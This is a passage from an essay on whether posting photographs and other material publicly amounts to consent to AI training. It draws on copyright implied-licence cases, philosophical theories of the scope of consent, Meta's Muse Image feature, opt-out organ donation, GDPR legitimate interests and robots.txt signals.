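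Even people who read the terms may not have learned that their work could be used to train AI. Gerald Carter, who founded the stock-photo company Diversity Photos, signed an agreement with Adobe in 2018. Adobe launched its image generator Firefly in 2023, and Carter says that it trained the system on his whole library. PetaPixel's *He Tried to Stop Adobe From Training its AI* (2026) reports that he rejected the fee Adobe offered and then lost in arbitration. According to AI Productivity, the arbitrator held that a phrase in the contract about "new features and services" was broad enough to cover training. Carter could have read the whole contract in 2018 without learning that his photos would be used for an image generator. *Training AI on User-Generated Content* notes that Meta could begin training on Americans' posts without notifying them specifically, so users would have had to keep rereading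 the terms to find out.

### The implied licence

Copyright law has a form of tacit consent called an implied licence, which is permission to use a work that a court infers from the owner's conduct. A company that has copied someone's photographs can raise it as a defence to infringement. Pomerantz (2025), in *Implied Licenses in the Age of AI*, explains that courts traditionally looked for three things: someone requested the work, the creator made it and delivered it to that person, and the creator intended that person to copy and distribute it. An AI developer whose crawler collects a blogger's pictures does not meet the first condition, because it never asked her for them.

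Many courts have since relaxed the test and now ask whether the conduct of both sides as a whole shows an intention to permit the use. They draw on a 1927 patent case in which the Supreme Court said that an owner grants a licence by any conduct from which another person "may properly infer that the owner consents to his use". Silence can be enough where one would expect an objecting owner to speak up.

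The leading case for the web is the District of Nevada's *Field v. Google, Inc* (2006). Google's crawler stored a copy of each page it visited, and search results often included a "Cached" link to that copy. Blake Field, a lawyer and writer, knew this and knew that a site owner could prevent it with a "no-archive" tag, a short instruction in a page's code that takes seconds to add. He wrote 51 pieces in three days, registered the copyrights and posted the pieces on a website that allowed all crawlers. He deliberately left out the tag, waited for Google to copy the pages and sued for $2,550,000. The court found that he had set out to manufacture a claim, and ruled that Google had an implied licence.

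Simmons could accept nearly all of this. Field knew that leaving out the tag would lead Google to show the copies, and he knew how to refuse. He would have lost almost nothing by refusing, because a page with the tag still appeared in search results. He had no deadline, but he didn't need one because he could stop the use at any time. Google removed the links promptly when it learned of the suit. The tag was also a recognised standard that Google honoured, and Google could not have contacted the owners of billions of pages individually. If anything, Field went beyond silence, because he wanted Google to copy his pages.

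The court also ruled for Google on several other grounds, including fair use and estoppel. Estoppel prevents a person from asserting a right after leading someone else to rely on his not asserting it. The idea is useful for the moral question too, because it can be unfair for someone to complain even if he never consented. Both consent and estoppel applied to Field, but an owner who had never heard of the tag would not have misled anyone.

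Other courts have applied the licence to similar cases but refused to extend it much further. Pomerantz describes *Parker v. Yahoo!* (2008), in which an author who knew how to stop search engines from caching his work, but did not do so, lost for the same reason as Field. In *MidlevelU v. ACI* (2021), a company had republished articles from a blog's open feed, and the court held that the blog's permission to search crawlers did not extend to the company. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a news-monitoring service argued that the Associated Press had licensed its copying by not blocking crawlers. The court rejected this argument, partly because accepting it would force every owner to take precautions against copiers who ought to ask permission. Meltwater had also reserved the right to disregard some blocking instructions, which weakened its case for treating their absence as consent.

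Lee and colleagues think the implied licence fits some stages of building an AI system better than others. A training dataset is broadly like the archives that courts have already allowed. Training a model is harder to fit within the licence because it is a new use, and generating new works from the material is harder still because many owners strenuously object. They conclude that fair use would be a better basis for generation, because it applies whether or not the owner consents. Voluntary posting could still help a developer's fair-use defence without amounting to a licence.

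Pomerantz is more open to extending the licence to training, but only under conditions that she thinks do not yet hold. She reads the cases as requiring that industry practice make clear to owners that inaction may count as permission, and that the owner knew how to prevent the use and chose not to. Owners now have several ways to signal that they don't want their work used for training. If these become standard, she argues, courts may treat the lack of a signal as permission. But she cautions that a model may compete with a site, whereas search engines generally send visitors to it, and that small creators may lack the resources to use the signals.

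Her argument would not help a developer with the 2012 photographs, since the signals did not exist when the blogger posted them. For later posts, the argument depends on what "knew" means. Field actually knew about the tag. Pomerantz suggests that a widespread norm could put owners on notice, which would bind people who don't know about the signals but supposedly should. The same step from awareness to constructive notice went wrong for Ms Hughes. That step is easier to defend for a publisher with technical staff than for someone who takes pictures of birds.

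The missing deadline matters for training, although it didn't for caching, which an owner could stop at any time. Google could take down Field's cached pages within days, but developers generally can't remove a photograph's influence from a model they have already trained. The blogger therefore needs to object before training begins, and she can't tell from a crawler's visit when that will be.

Courts have had few occasions to decide whether posting in public implies consent to AI training. Pomerantz wrote in 2025 that implied licence had not yet featured in major litigation over training. In November 2025, a German court addressed implied consent in a suit against OpenAI by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs. The court rejected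 implied consent, Meese writes, because training was not a common and expected use that rights holders should anticipate. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* describes the holding more narrowly, as being about memorising and reproducing lyrics. The case is an imperfect test of public posting because the lyrics were not freely available online with the owners' consent and GEMA had reserved its rights. The judgment was not yet final when Meese wrote.

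If the Munich court's reasoning depends only on which uses are common and expected, it has the awkward consequence that developers could acquire consent simply by training on everyone's work until owners came to expect it. Training is already far more common than it was in 2012, and owners increasingly expect it.

The main American decisions of 2025 did not decide whether posting in public is tacit consent to AI training. IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) discusses three of them, all decided on fair use. In one, the legal publisher Thomson Reuters had refused to license its material to ROSS Intelligence, which then trained a competing research tool on text derived from it. ROSS could hardly have claimed tacit consent after an express refusal, and the fair use defense it raised instead failed.

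## Whether permission for one use covers a new one

The photo blogger has actually given permission at least a few times, when she let the local newspaper reprint a picture. Suppose the editor now wants to use an AI image generator to turn one of those pictures into a cartoon and print it. Whether he already has her consent for the cartoon depends on the scope of the permission she gave for reprinting.

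Tom Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent* (2021) is the most detailed philosophical treatment of this problem. In *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, Woodard gives the example of a woman who lets a friend stay in her summer home, and asks whether the friend may also bring a partner or a dog. Dougherty considers whether the answer depends on what the woman had in mind, what she communicated, or what the evidence supports.

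### Three accounts of scope

On the mental account, consent covers whatever the person intended to permit. The friend may bring the dog if and only if the owner meant to release her from the duty not to bring it. The argument for this view appeals to autonomy, since controlling whether one consents has little point unless one also controls what one consents to.

Intentions can't settle every detail, though, because nobody has every feature of an act in mind. Manson, in *The Scope of Consent*, a chapter with the same title as Dougherty's book, imagines a patient who lets a clinician take blood without knowing that the syringe comes from Scotland. The patient can't have intended to permit the use of a Scottish syringe, yet the clinician does nothing wrong by using one. Manson argues that the patient only has to have in mind the features that make the act require permission. The clinician needs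 permission to puncture the patient's skin, but not to use Scottish goods.

The communicative account adds that the other party must understand the permission. The dog may come only if the owner intended to allow it and the friend understood that she was allowing it. Defenders say that consent is supposed to give people control over how others behave, and that the owner has no such control if her friend isn't acting on her permission.

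Dougherty rejects both accounts because they make the person's intention necessary. In Woodard's version of the objection, the homeowner says "Please, bring your dog!" believing that her friend has a golden retriever, but the dog is a Labrador. The friend still seems to have permission to bring it, even if the homeowner privately wanted no Labradors in the house.

On Dougherty's own account, an act falls within the scope of someone's consent if there is enough evidence to interpret her as intending her consent to cover it. The evidence already available to the other party must support this interpretation, and so must the evidence he would have after making the inquiries he ought to make. Conventions, past dealings and knowledge of the person all count, and none automatically outranks the others. The more harm a misunderstanding would do, the more evidence is needed. The friend with the dog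 can consider how people usually treat such invitations, but she can also ask.

In *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, Ichikawa (2022) objects that Dougherty's principle confuses having consent with having good evidence of it. A neighbour asks to use Ichikawa's back yard to meet a few friends. Ichikawa nods and says yes, but a passing train drowns out the words. Ichikawa thinks the neighbour has permission but also a duty to check. Under the principle, the neighbour doesn't have permission yet and could get it by investigating, without Ichikawa doing anything more. The principle has worse results for a doctor with a foreign degree who works among xenophobic patients. Until she has checked that a patient's consent extends to foreign-trained doctors, operating on him would count as assault, even if he has no such prejudice.

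Ichikawa seems right that we discover permission by inquiring, rather than create it. But both views lead to much the same advice for someone deciding whether to go ahead, which is to find out first. They differ when someone goes ahead carelessly and the other person turns out to have been willing. Dougherty would say the careless person acted without consent, while Ichikawa would say they had consent but were reckless about it.

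Woodard objects that the evidential account is hard to apply, because the parties will often disagree about which interpretations are reasonable. The editor's case isn't hard, though, because the blogger agreed to each reprint separately, a cartoon made from her picture differs from a reprint, and he has her phone number and could call her to ask.

### The norms of the setting

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, starts from the information rather than from anyone's consent. Her theory of contextual integrity, set out at length in *Privacy in Context* (2010), holds that information carries the norms of the setting in which a person shared it. Those norms specify the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or for a fee. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's symptoms, but telling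 the patient's employer the same thing would break the norms because the employer is the wrong recipient.

Nissenbaum applies this to public information too. *Can AI be Consentful?*, by Giada Pistilli and Bruna Trevelin, gives two examples. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites and built a facial recognition tool that police forces came to use. The photographs were already public, but people had posted them to share holidays and headshots, and Clearview used them to identify strangers. The American retailer Target used purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products to work out which customers were pregnant. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that shoppers could hardly have foreseen this. In Nissenbaum's terms, the type of information had changed from shopping to health.

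Contextual integrity doesn't directly determine what anyone consented to. Consent is only one of the terms on which information can pass, so a flow can be appropriate without it, as when the law requires a doctor to report an infectious disease. A patient can also consent to an unusual flow, such as by asking her doctor to write to her employer. But when people set no explicit limits, the norms of the setting are good evidence of what they meant. Manson similarly argues that, with consent in general, people can leave most limits unstated because they share common practices.

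Nissenbaum's theory allows for new practices. A breach of established norms creates a presumption against a practice, but its defenders can rebut that presumption by showing that the practice serves the values and purposes of the setting better than the old one did. So her theory, unlike the Munich court's test of what is common and expected, needn't approve of scraping merely because everyone has come to expect it.

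### Muse Image

Meta, which owns Instagram, launched an image generator called Muse Image on 7 July 2026. Users of its Meta AI chatbot could name a public Instagram account in a prompt, and the system would make a new picture from that account's public photographs. Ticong (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent* that users could put a person from the posts into an invented scene with a particular outfit or location. Using photographs as reference material for a particular picture is different from training on them, so permission to train would not obviously have covered this use.

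Meta included adults' public accounts by default and excluded private accounts and those of users under 18. Thurrott's *Meta's New AI Image Generator Can Use Public Instagram Photos* quotes a support page on which Meta said it would notify people when a public account reused their content in remixes, stickers or templates, but not when someone used it with Meta's AI features.

To opt out, an account holder had to turn off two switches on the "Sharing and reuse" page of Instagram's settings, one for posts and one for reels (short videos). According to Android Authority's *Got a public Instagram account?* (2026), a single heading covered both reuse on Instagram and use with AI. Someone who was happy with remixes but didn't want strangers generating pictures of her apparently couldn't allow only the remixes. Turning the switches off also left existing AI images in place.

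Objections came quickly. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the setting should be opt-in and that people who had posted years earlier could not have expected this use. In a statement to Axios for *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), the talent agency CAA called for "clear, documented consent" and said artists should be able to restrict and monitor how others use their likeness. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out. Ticong adds that a fabricated picture could suggest someone had endorsed a product, and that people who earn their living through a public profile can't easily make it private.

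Meta at first defended the feature by pointing to its safeguards and "easy-to-use controls", but withdrew it on 10 July. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta said it had meant to offer a useful creative tool and to give people control over whether others could reference their public content in this way. It said it had heard the feedback that the feature "missed the mark". Meta did not claim that account holders had given permission.

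Suppose the blogger has also posted pictures of herself on a public Instagram account since 2015 and has never looked at the reuse settings. On the mental account, she permitted what she intended to, which was probably for people to look at the pictures and perhaps share them. Meta might reply that AI, like the Scottish syringe, is a detail of the method that she didn't need to have in mind. That might be true of the software that resizes her photographs, but making a picture of her in a place she has never been, doing something she never did, seems to need separate permission. Someone could deny that she has any right against such pictures, but they would then be claiming that Meta never needed her consent, which is a different question from whether she gave it.

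Other account holders may well have thought, when they posted, that anyone could do anything with their pictures. On the mental account, these users permitted Muse Image, so whether a user consented depends on thoughts that Meta had no way of knowing. On the communicative account, they had not consented unless they had said so and somebody had understood it.

The evidential account gives Meta its best chance of justifying presumed consent, because people's settings can be evidence of what they accept. Engadget's *Meta's new Muse Image model accepts Instagram accounts as a prompt* reported that existing settings for the reuse of photographs would apply to the new feature, although Android Authority described the settings as newly added. If a woman had deliberately let strangers remix her photographs, that would be some evidence that she didn't mind them making new things out of her posts.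 It would be fairly weak evidence about AI images, because she would hear about the remixes but not the AI images. If she had never changed the settings, they would not be evidence of what she accepts.

On Dougherty's account, Meta also had a duty to inquire, which it could easily have met by asking users in an app they open all the time. Its help page *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* describes a separate scheme in which Meta does ask. People take a photograph of themselves and choose who can make pictures with it: only themselves, followers they approve, followers they follow back, or everyone. Meta notifies them when someone uses their likeness, and they can delete the results. A woman who reads these options and picks "Everyone" has permitted strangers to generate pictures of her, on any of the three accounts of consent.

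Another of Manson's principles is that people should make known any limits that depart from the shared background. For example, a patient with a phobia of Scottish things should mention it before the clinician picks up the syringe. A defender could use this principle to argue that Instagram users with strong feelings about AI should have turned off the switches. But the principle puts the burden on whoever departs from the shared background, and in July 2026 that was Meta, which introduced practices different from those its users had posted under.

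Contextual integrity also counts against the feature. The pictures still showed the same people, but strangers could now receive invented scenes instead of records of real events, without the subjects knowing. The presumption is easier to rebut for some uses than for others. If the blogger and her sister have made silly pictures of each other for years, the sister may well have permission to put the blogger on the moon for a birthday card. A stranger who types in the same account name does not, because consenting to one person's use doesn't mean consenting to another's.

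The feature could also affect other people who appear in an account holder's photographs, and she can't consent for them. Ticong notes that Meta did not explain how Muse Image would treat a child who appeared in an adult's public post. Manson observes that parents can waive some of the duties that others owe to their children, but an aunt who posts a picture of her nephew can't waive them.

### Agreeing to training and agreeing to outputs

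Muse Image was a new use of old photographs. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that even people who specifically agree to have their data used to train AI cannot meaningfully agree to everything the trained model might produce. Their main example is a voice actor who records material for a text-to-speech system and expressly permits its use for audiobooks. The same model could imitate him making political endorsements, giving financial advice or delivering hate speech. They conclude that such consent can't really be informed.

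This is too demanding as a general claim about consent. In Manson's example, someone lends her car without knowing which way the borrower will turn at each junction, and he needn't call her every time he turns. Her permission leaves many details open, such as his route to the shops, but it still has limits, since he may not sell the car.

The voice actor agreed only to audiobooks, so a political endorsement in his voice falls outside his consent on any of the three accounts. He didn't need to foresee that endorsement to exclude it, just as the car's owner doesn't need to foresee every possible buyer. The example therefore shows how someone could exceed the actor's consent, but it gives no reason to doubt that his permission for audiobooks was meaningful. A contract that let the company use his voice for any purpose would be a better example for Pistilli and Trevelin, because he would have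 very little idea what he was agreeing to.

In medical research, people already consent to uses that nobody can yet describe. Biobanks store blood, tissue and health data for studies that scientists may not think of for another twenty years, and many ask volunteers for broad consent, which extends to later studies of a general kind. Pistilli and Trevelin write that consent to take part in a research study doesn't "extend indefinitely to future studies", which is true when the consent is to one particular study. Manson sees no difficulty in principle with broad consent. A volunteer who permits research does not thereby permit the biobank to sell her data or let the police or insurance companies use it.

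The Common Rule, the American federal rules on research with human subjects, lets volunteers consent in advance to studies that haven't yet been specified. Researchers who seek this broad consent must describe in general terms the types of research they may do and say how long they may keep and use the material. Unless they plan to tell volunteers about each study, they must also warn that volunteers won't learn the details and might have refused some of the studies if asked. Under one option in the rules, a review board, rather than the researchers, must check that a later study falls within the scope of the original consent.

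Manson adds a complication that helps Pistilli and Trevelin. In medical ethics, informed consent involves a duty to give people specific information about specific acts, and whether broad consent can satisfy that doctrine is a separate question. If it can't, consent to AI training probably can't either. But people can waive a right without meeting the strictest standard of informed consent, as they do whenever they lend things.

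Much AI training lacks the features that make broad consent reasonable. Consent to "health research" excludes many uses, but consent to "training AI" leaves open almost anything the finished system might do. A company could ask for narrower consent. The blogger might let it train models that sort and caption photographs, provided it never uses her pictures to generate images of identifiable people. Under SAG-AFTRA's similar agreements with the voice companies Replica Studios and Narrativ, actors can opt in or out and have some say over how the companies use their voices. Pistilli and Trevelin question how well these agreements will protect actors.

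Their doubt is partly about withdrawal. A person who leaves a biobank can usually stop future studies, though nobody can remove her data from published results. Withdrawing from a trained model is harder because the model keeps producing new material. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a partial remedy in which developers split the training data into portions, so that they can remove someone's data by retraining only part of the system. This becomes expensive for large models and can't recall outputs that people have already shared. Consent to something irreversible, such as most surgery, can still be valid, provided the person knew it was irreversible. The problem is greater for a voice or a face, which a model can keep imitating after the person has died and can no longer object.

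Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which people's consent helps build systems that later restrict their choices. Someone who shares her financial history may help train a lending model that then refuses her a loan. This risk is a reason to think carefully before agreeing, and perhaps for regulators to step in. It doesn't show that she failed to consent, because people can validly agree to things that narrow their later options, as they do when they take out a mortgage.

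The blogger's bird pictures are much closer to a blood sample than to the actor's voice. A model trained on a billion images will usually produce birds that nobody could trace to her, so she loses little by not knowing about them in advance, and a broad permission with a few firm exclusions might well be enough. The actor has to worry about each new thing the system says in his voice. His consent can exclude political endorsements, but if the company publishes the model for anyone to download, no review board can stop a stranger from generating one. Even if he knew about that risk when he signed, he didn't permit the endorsement. The risk does give him a good reason to ask, before he records anything, who will be able to use the model.

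## Opt-out rules and the difference between a default and consent

Muse Image used an opt-out rule, which allows a use unless the person objects. Much of the European law on AI training works similarly. Such a rule sets a default, which determines only what happens when people do nothing. People defend these rules on two grounds. One is that anyone who could have objected and didn't has tacitly consented. The other is that the use is justified without consent, and letting people opt out is a concession. If the photo blogger never heard of the rule, she didn't consent by staying silent, but the use might still be justified on the second ground.

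### Organ donation

Philosophers have worked out this distinction most carefully for organ donation. Since 2020, English law has deemed most adults to have consented to donating their organs after death unless they refused while alive. Relatives can prevent a donation by giving information that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the dead person would not have consented. This rule is odd if the person's silence was itself consent. In Simmons's boardroom example, the chairman wouldn't cancel a member's silent agreement because the member's brother later said he would have preferred another day. The rule makes more sense if doctors are relying on predicted consent, an estimate of what the person would have said.

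Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, argues that opt-out systems don't need to presume consent, because a person either has consented or hasn't, whatever her attitude to the use of her organs. He thinks that under the right background conditions, failing to register an objection is a way of consenting, so surgeons have the actual consent of everyone who didn't opt out. In *Tacitly consenting to donate one's organs* (2011), Govert den Hartogh similarly holds that silence can count as genuine consent by convention or by law, provided that the person is fully informed about what her silence means and that registering dissent isn't too burdensome for her. These conditions are close to Simmons's.

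De Wispelaere (2011), in *Tacitly opting out of organ donation*, replies that Saunders's argument works only if the act (or deliberate inaction) is enough for consent, whatever the person's attitude. Saunders would have to say that a man who has always meant to opt out, but keeps putting off the form, has consented. Those who think consent is a state of mind would say he hasn't, and that his silence is misleading evidence. The boardroom example makes Saunders's view look better than it is, because a member who objects only has to speak up, while people put off paperwork about their own deaths for reasons unrelated to whether they want to donate their organs.

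The information condition is easier to meet. When the Dutch parliament passed its opt-out law, U-Today's *Donor by default* reported that every adult would receive a form twice and that those who did not object would be registered as donors. Someone who reads both letters and does nothing is fairly close to the silent board member. Some critics prefer mandated choice, which requires everyone to answer yes or no. Saunders (2023), in *Opt-out, mandated choice, and informed consent*, replies that they are comparing mandated choice accompanied by a public education campaign with an opt-out system that lacks one. He argues that if the state also wrote to every individual under an opt-out system, that should address the worry about informed consent too. This seems a fair reply about information, but mandated choice also avoids the need to interpret silence.

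In an earlier paper, *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation* (2010), Saunders defends opt-out donation without treating silence as consent. He responds to the objection that some people who fail to opt out would not actually consent, arguing that their consent isn't needed. He borrows the idea of normative consent from the political philosopher David Estlund, who argues that when it would be wrong to refuse consent, the refusal may have no moral force. In Estlund's example, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and tells a passenger to help the injured. The passenger can't escape her authority by refusing it, because refusing would be wrong. Saunders suggests that it may also be wrong to refuse one's organs to others after death, and that if so, the missing consent doesn't matter.

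One difficulty is that wrongful refusals usually have force. It may be mean to refuse to lend a neighbour a ladder, but he still has no right to take it. Lives are at stake in the cases of Estlund's passenger and Saunders's donor, and it is not obvious how much less would be enough to void a refusal. A second difficulty is that if wrongful refusals are void, surgeons could apparently ignore people who opted out as well. The best answer is probably that some people have weighty reasons to refuse, such as religious ones, and no official can reliably tell whose reasons are good enough, so the law exempts everyone who opts out. That is a sensible reason for an opt-out rule, but it doesn't imply that those who didn't opt out consented.

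The two defences give different answers when a person dies without ever having heard of the register. Surgeons who rely on tacit consent have no permission to take her organs, while those who rely on the claim that consent isn't needed may go ahead. The same test applies to the rules on AI training.

### Legitimate interests and the right to object

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not allow a company to treat silence, inactivity or pre-ticked boxes as consent. Consent requires a statement or "a clear affirmative action". But consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data.

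The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has twice applied these rules to AI. In July 2026, in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, issued for public consultation, the EDPB took the view that putting personal data on an open web page isn't consent to scraping, and neither is a site's failure to block crawlers. Developers who scrape will rarely be able to rely on consent, because they have no relationship with the people concerned and generally can't identify and ask them all.

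Developers mostly rely instead on what the GDPR calls legitimate interests. This ground lets a company use people's data without their consent if it can show three things. It must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, such as building a chatbot to assist users. It must need the personal data for that purpose, meaning that no less intrusive method, such as using synthetic data, would work equally well. And the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest.

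The people concerned can then object under Article 21 of the GDPR on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override theirs. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) says a company can voluntarily offer a stronger, unconditional opt-out to improve its position in the balancing. It also suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people can object in time. This resembles the period for objections that Simmons requires, but here it protects people's interests and does not make their silence count as agreement.

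The balancing depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect the use. Opinion 28/2024 tells regulators to consider factors including whether the data was public, the person's relationship with the company, the site's privacy settings, and whether the person knows their data is online. A company can't create the expectation merely by mentioning training in its privacy policy. The 2026 draft gives the example of someone who uploads material to an open sharing platform that doesn't prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen. She can reasonably expect developers to train on the material, but not if the platform blocks crawlers and publicly forbids the use of its users' data for AI.

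The EDPB does not claim that the uploader in the permissive example has tacitly consented, though she closely resembles someone who has. Her expectation counts in the developer's favour even if she hates the idea, but the developer can still lose. In another of the draft's examples, an organisation that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no measures against misuse can't rely on legitimate interests, even though the recordings were public. The EDPB also warns that although people may now know that others reuse what they post, they can't be taken to expect every use by every company. This partly answers the worry that developers could make scraping acceptable just by doing enough of it, since expectations are only one factor. But those expectations will presumably still shift in the developers' favour.

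The rule doesn't rest on tacit consent. This is clearest in the case of people who never hear about the training. A developer doesn't have to notify people individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB's example is a developer that gathers twenty years of social media and forum posts, without direct identifiers, from thousands or millions of people. It can publish the information on its own website, as long as it also has other safeguards. A developer that collects recent messages from a closed group of 5,000 people, and has their names and email addresses, must write to them. Someone who posted on a forum in 2006 doesn't consent by ignoring a notice on the website of a company she has never heard of. Her data may go into the model because the developer's interests outweigh hers, and she can use her right to object only if she finds out.

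### Meta's posts in Cologne

In April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU unless they objected by 26 May. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, a consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied for an injunction on 12 May. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused the injunction on 23 May, and Meta started on schedule, as Taylor Wessing (2025) reports.

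Meta had relied on its legitimate interests. The court found no breach of the GDPR or of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large platforms. The law firm Freshfields (2025) finds the ruling convincing and notes that Meta had by then developed safeguards, including a right to object and technical measures to make people harder to identify. The ruling is final, according to Loschelder (2025), but it came in an expedited proceeding. Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision* describes the court's review as preliminary. The ruling is therefore weaker evidence of what the law requires than a judgment after a full trial would be.

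Meta could reasonably have argued that users tacitly consented if they knew about the date and let it pass without minding, like the blogger who read her host's email in 2024. It couldn't have argued this about someone who made her posts public in 2011 and then forgot her password. A company would want to rely on legitimate interests because that legal basis covers both kinds of user.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

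EU governments want to write this approach into the GDPR. The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). A new Article 88bis would expressly allow companies to process personal data for developing and running AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Many developers already do this, but its legality has been disputed.

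How much protection would remain is also disputed. Cornelißen says that companies would still have to balance their interests against those of the people concerned, because the legal ground they would be using requires it. The Council would also extend the right to object to all AI processing, whichever legal ground a company relied on. In *AI* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb argues instead that AI companies' interests would prevail automatically, even over those of people who had never been their customers, and Max Schrems calls the change "digital expropriation". Cornelißen's reading of the balancing test seems closer to the legal ground that the article invokes. But noyb correctly points out that the right to object adds little where companies rely on legitimate interests, since people already have it there and it covers only specific cases.

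None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported in October that the camps in Parliament were still far from agreement. The Council's proposal is explicitly based on the claim that consent isn't needed, so evidence that people never agreed to training wouldn't refute it. Critics have to show that the companies' interests don't carry enough weight or that the safeguards are too weak.

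### Reserving rights under copyright

The blogger has copyright in the photographs she took, separate from the privacy rights of the people in them. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The exception doesn't apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved this use in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means for works online. Lawyers disagree about how much generative model training the exception covers, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

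The directive creates an exception to copyright that applies to authors who make no reservation, whether or not they know about it, so their silence doesn't show that they agreed to mining. Some may have agreed, such as a publisher whose lawyers have read Article 4 and who decides to leave its site open. But the exception also covers photographs that the blogger posted in 2012, seven years before the directive existed. Article 3 allows research organisations and museums to mine works for scientific research even if the rights holder objects. The two articles are best read together as a judgment that scientific research justifies copying over an owner's objection, while other mining justifies it only if the owner hasn't objected.

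In December 2024 the British government proposed a similar exception, with an opt-out for rights holders, as its preferred change to UK copyright law. Writers, musicians and other artists campaigned against it, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. British law still has no opt-out rule for commercial training. Its exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains in Britain on the blogger's photographs needs a licence or some other legal defence.

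The EDPB connects copyright and data protection law in one of its examples. A developer of a text system uses only openly accessible material that people have clearly made public, leaves out works whose owners have objected to mining, and takes several measures to prevent the system from reproducing its training data. The EDPB thinks the balance would generally favour this developer. But the owner of a work is often not the person it shows. If the blogger reserves her rights in a portrait of her sister, the reservation happens to protect the sister too, though the sister has her own right to object under the GDPR either way.

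### How robots.txt works

The most common way to refuse crawlers is a robots.txt file, a text file at a fixed address on a website. The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed the format in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it as a proposed standard in 2022. A compliant crawler reads this file before it fetches anything else. It follows the rules that name it, or the rules for all crawlers if none name it, and stays away from any part of the site they disallow. For instance, a site owner can keep out OpenAI's training crawler by naming GPTBot and disallowing the whole site. If no rule applies, the crawler may fetch everything.

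A robots.txt file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it. Its rules identify crawlers by name rather than by purpose, so a site owner has to know which ones collect training data and update the list whenever a new one appears. She could disallow every crawler, but that would also exclude search engines. A crawler she allows may also pass on what it collects. For example, the non-profit Common Crawl publishes a huge archive of web pages, which researchers use for many kinds of studies and developers use to train models.

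The more serious problem for the blogger is that the file applies to a site, while she wants to control her photographs. On a hosted blog, the host usually writes the file and might admit or block AI crawlers against her wishes. Even if she moves to her own domain and blocks every AI crawler she can find, crawlers can still copy her picture of a kingfisher from the local newspaper's site, where the file doesn't block them.

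Suppose an artist lets a newspaper reprint her picture, and on her own site she reserves its use for AI training. She never authorised the newspaper to decide about training for her, so its failure to block a crawler is not evidence that she consents. She also has a decent argument that the training falls outside Article 4 of the EU copyright directive, which covers only works whose rights holders have not reserved their use. But a crawler can't detect her reservation from the newspaper's robots.txt file. This matters even if developers never needed her consent, because they were supposed to exclude the work of people who object, and she has objected as clearly as she can.

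Newer signals address parts of this problem. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group on a common vocabulary that would let owners allow one purpose, such as search, and refuse another, such as training. These preferences would still be tied to a location. Photographers can also write a refusal of data mining into an image file's metadata. The refusal then travels with each copy, but many sites strip out metadata when someone uploads a picture. The EDPB suggests that developers keep opt-out lists, where people could give details that identify them on particular sites and object before anyone collects their data. This would let the blogger object without controlling any site's robots.txt file, but she would have to give every developer more information about herself.

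### What objecting costs, and what asking would cost

A Dutch adult who doesn't want to donate her organs fills in one form that covers every hospital in the country. The blogger would have to find out which developers exist, work out which have her photographs, and object to each one separately. If there were two hundred of them and each objection took ten minutes, objecting would take her more than thirty hours, and next year there would be new developers. The EDPB accepts that even people who know scraping will happen find it difficult to keep their data away from scrapers. The blogger's silence towards most of these companies therefore fails Simmons's condition that objecting be reasonably easy, as well as his condition that she know she has been asked.

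The difficulty of opting out also weakens the other defence, though less directly. An opt-out rule is more considerate than a rule with no exemptions only to the extent that objectors can actually opt out. Legislators could make this much easier. For cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors, the Commission wanted to make sites respect a single setting in the user's browser. Cornelißen reports that the Council dropped this proposal and kept the banners, with a one-click refusal and a ban on asking again for four months. A single setting or register for AI training would help the blogger more than another right to object by letter.

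Developers may reply that an opt-in rule would leave out most of the data, and they are very likely right. Most people would never answer a request for permission, and nobody can even send one to whoever wrote an anonymous forum post in 2009. But developers who make this argument can hardly also claim that people who don't opt out have consented. If most people would ignore a request for permission out of inertia, most would ignore an invitation to object too. Their silence is then very little evidence of what they want under either rule.

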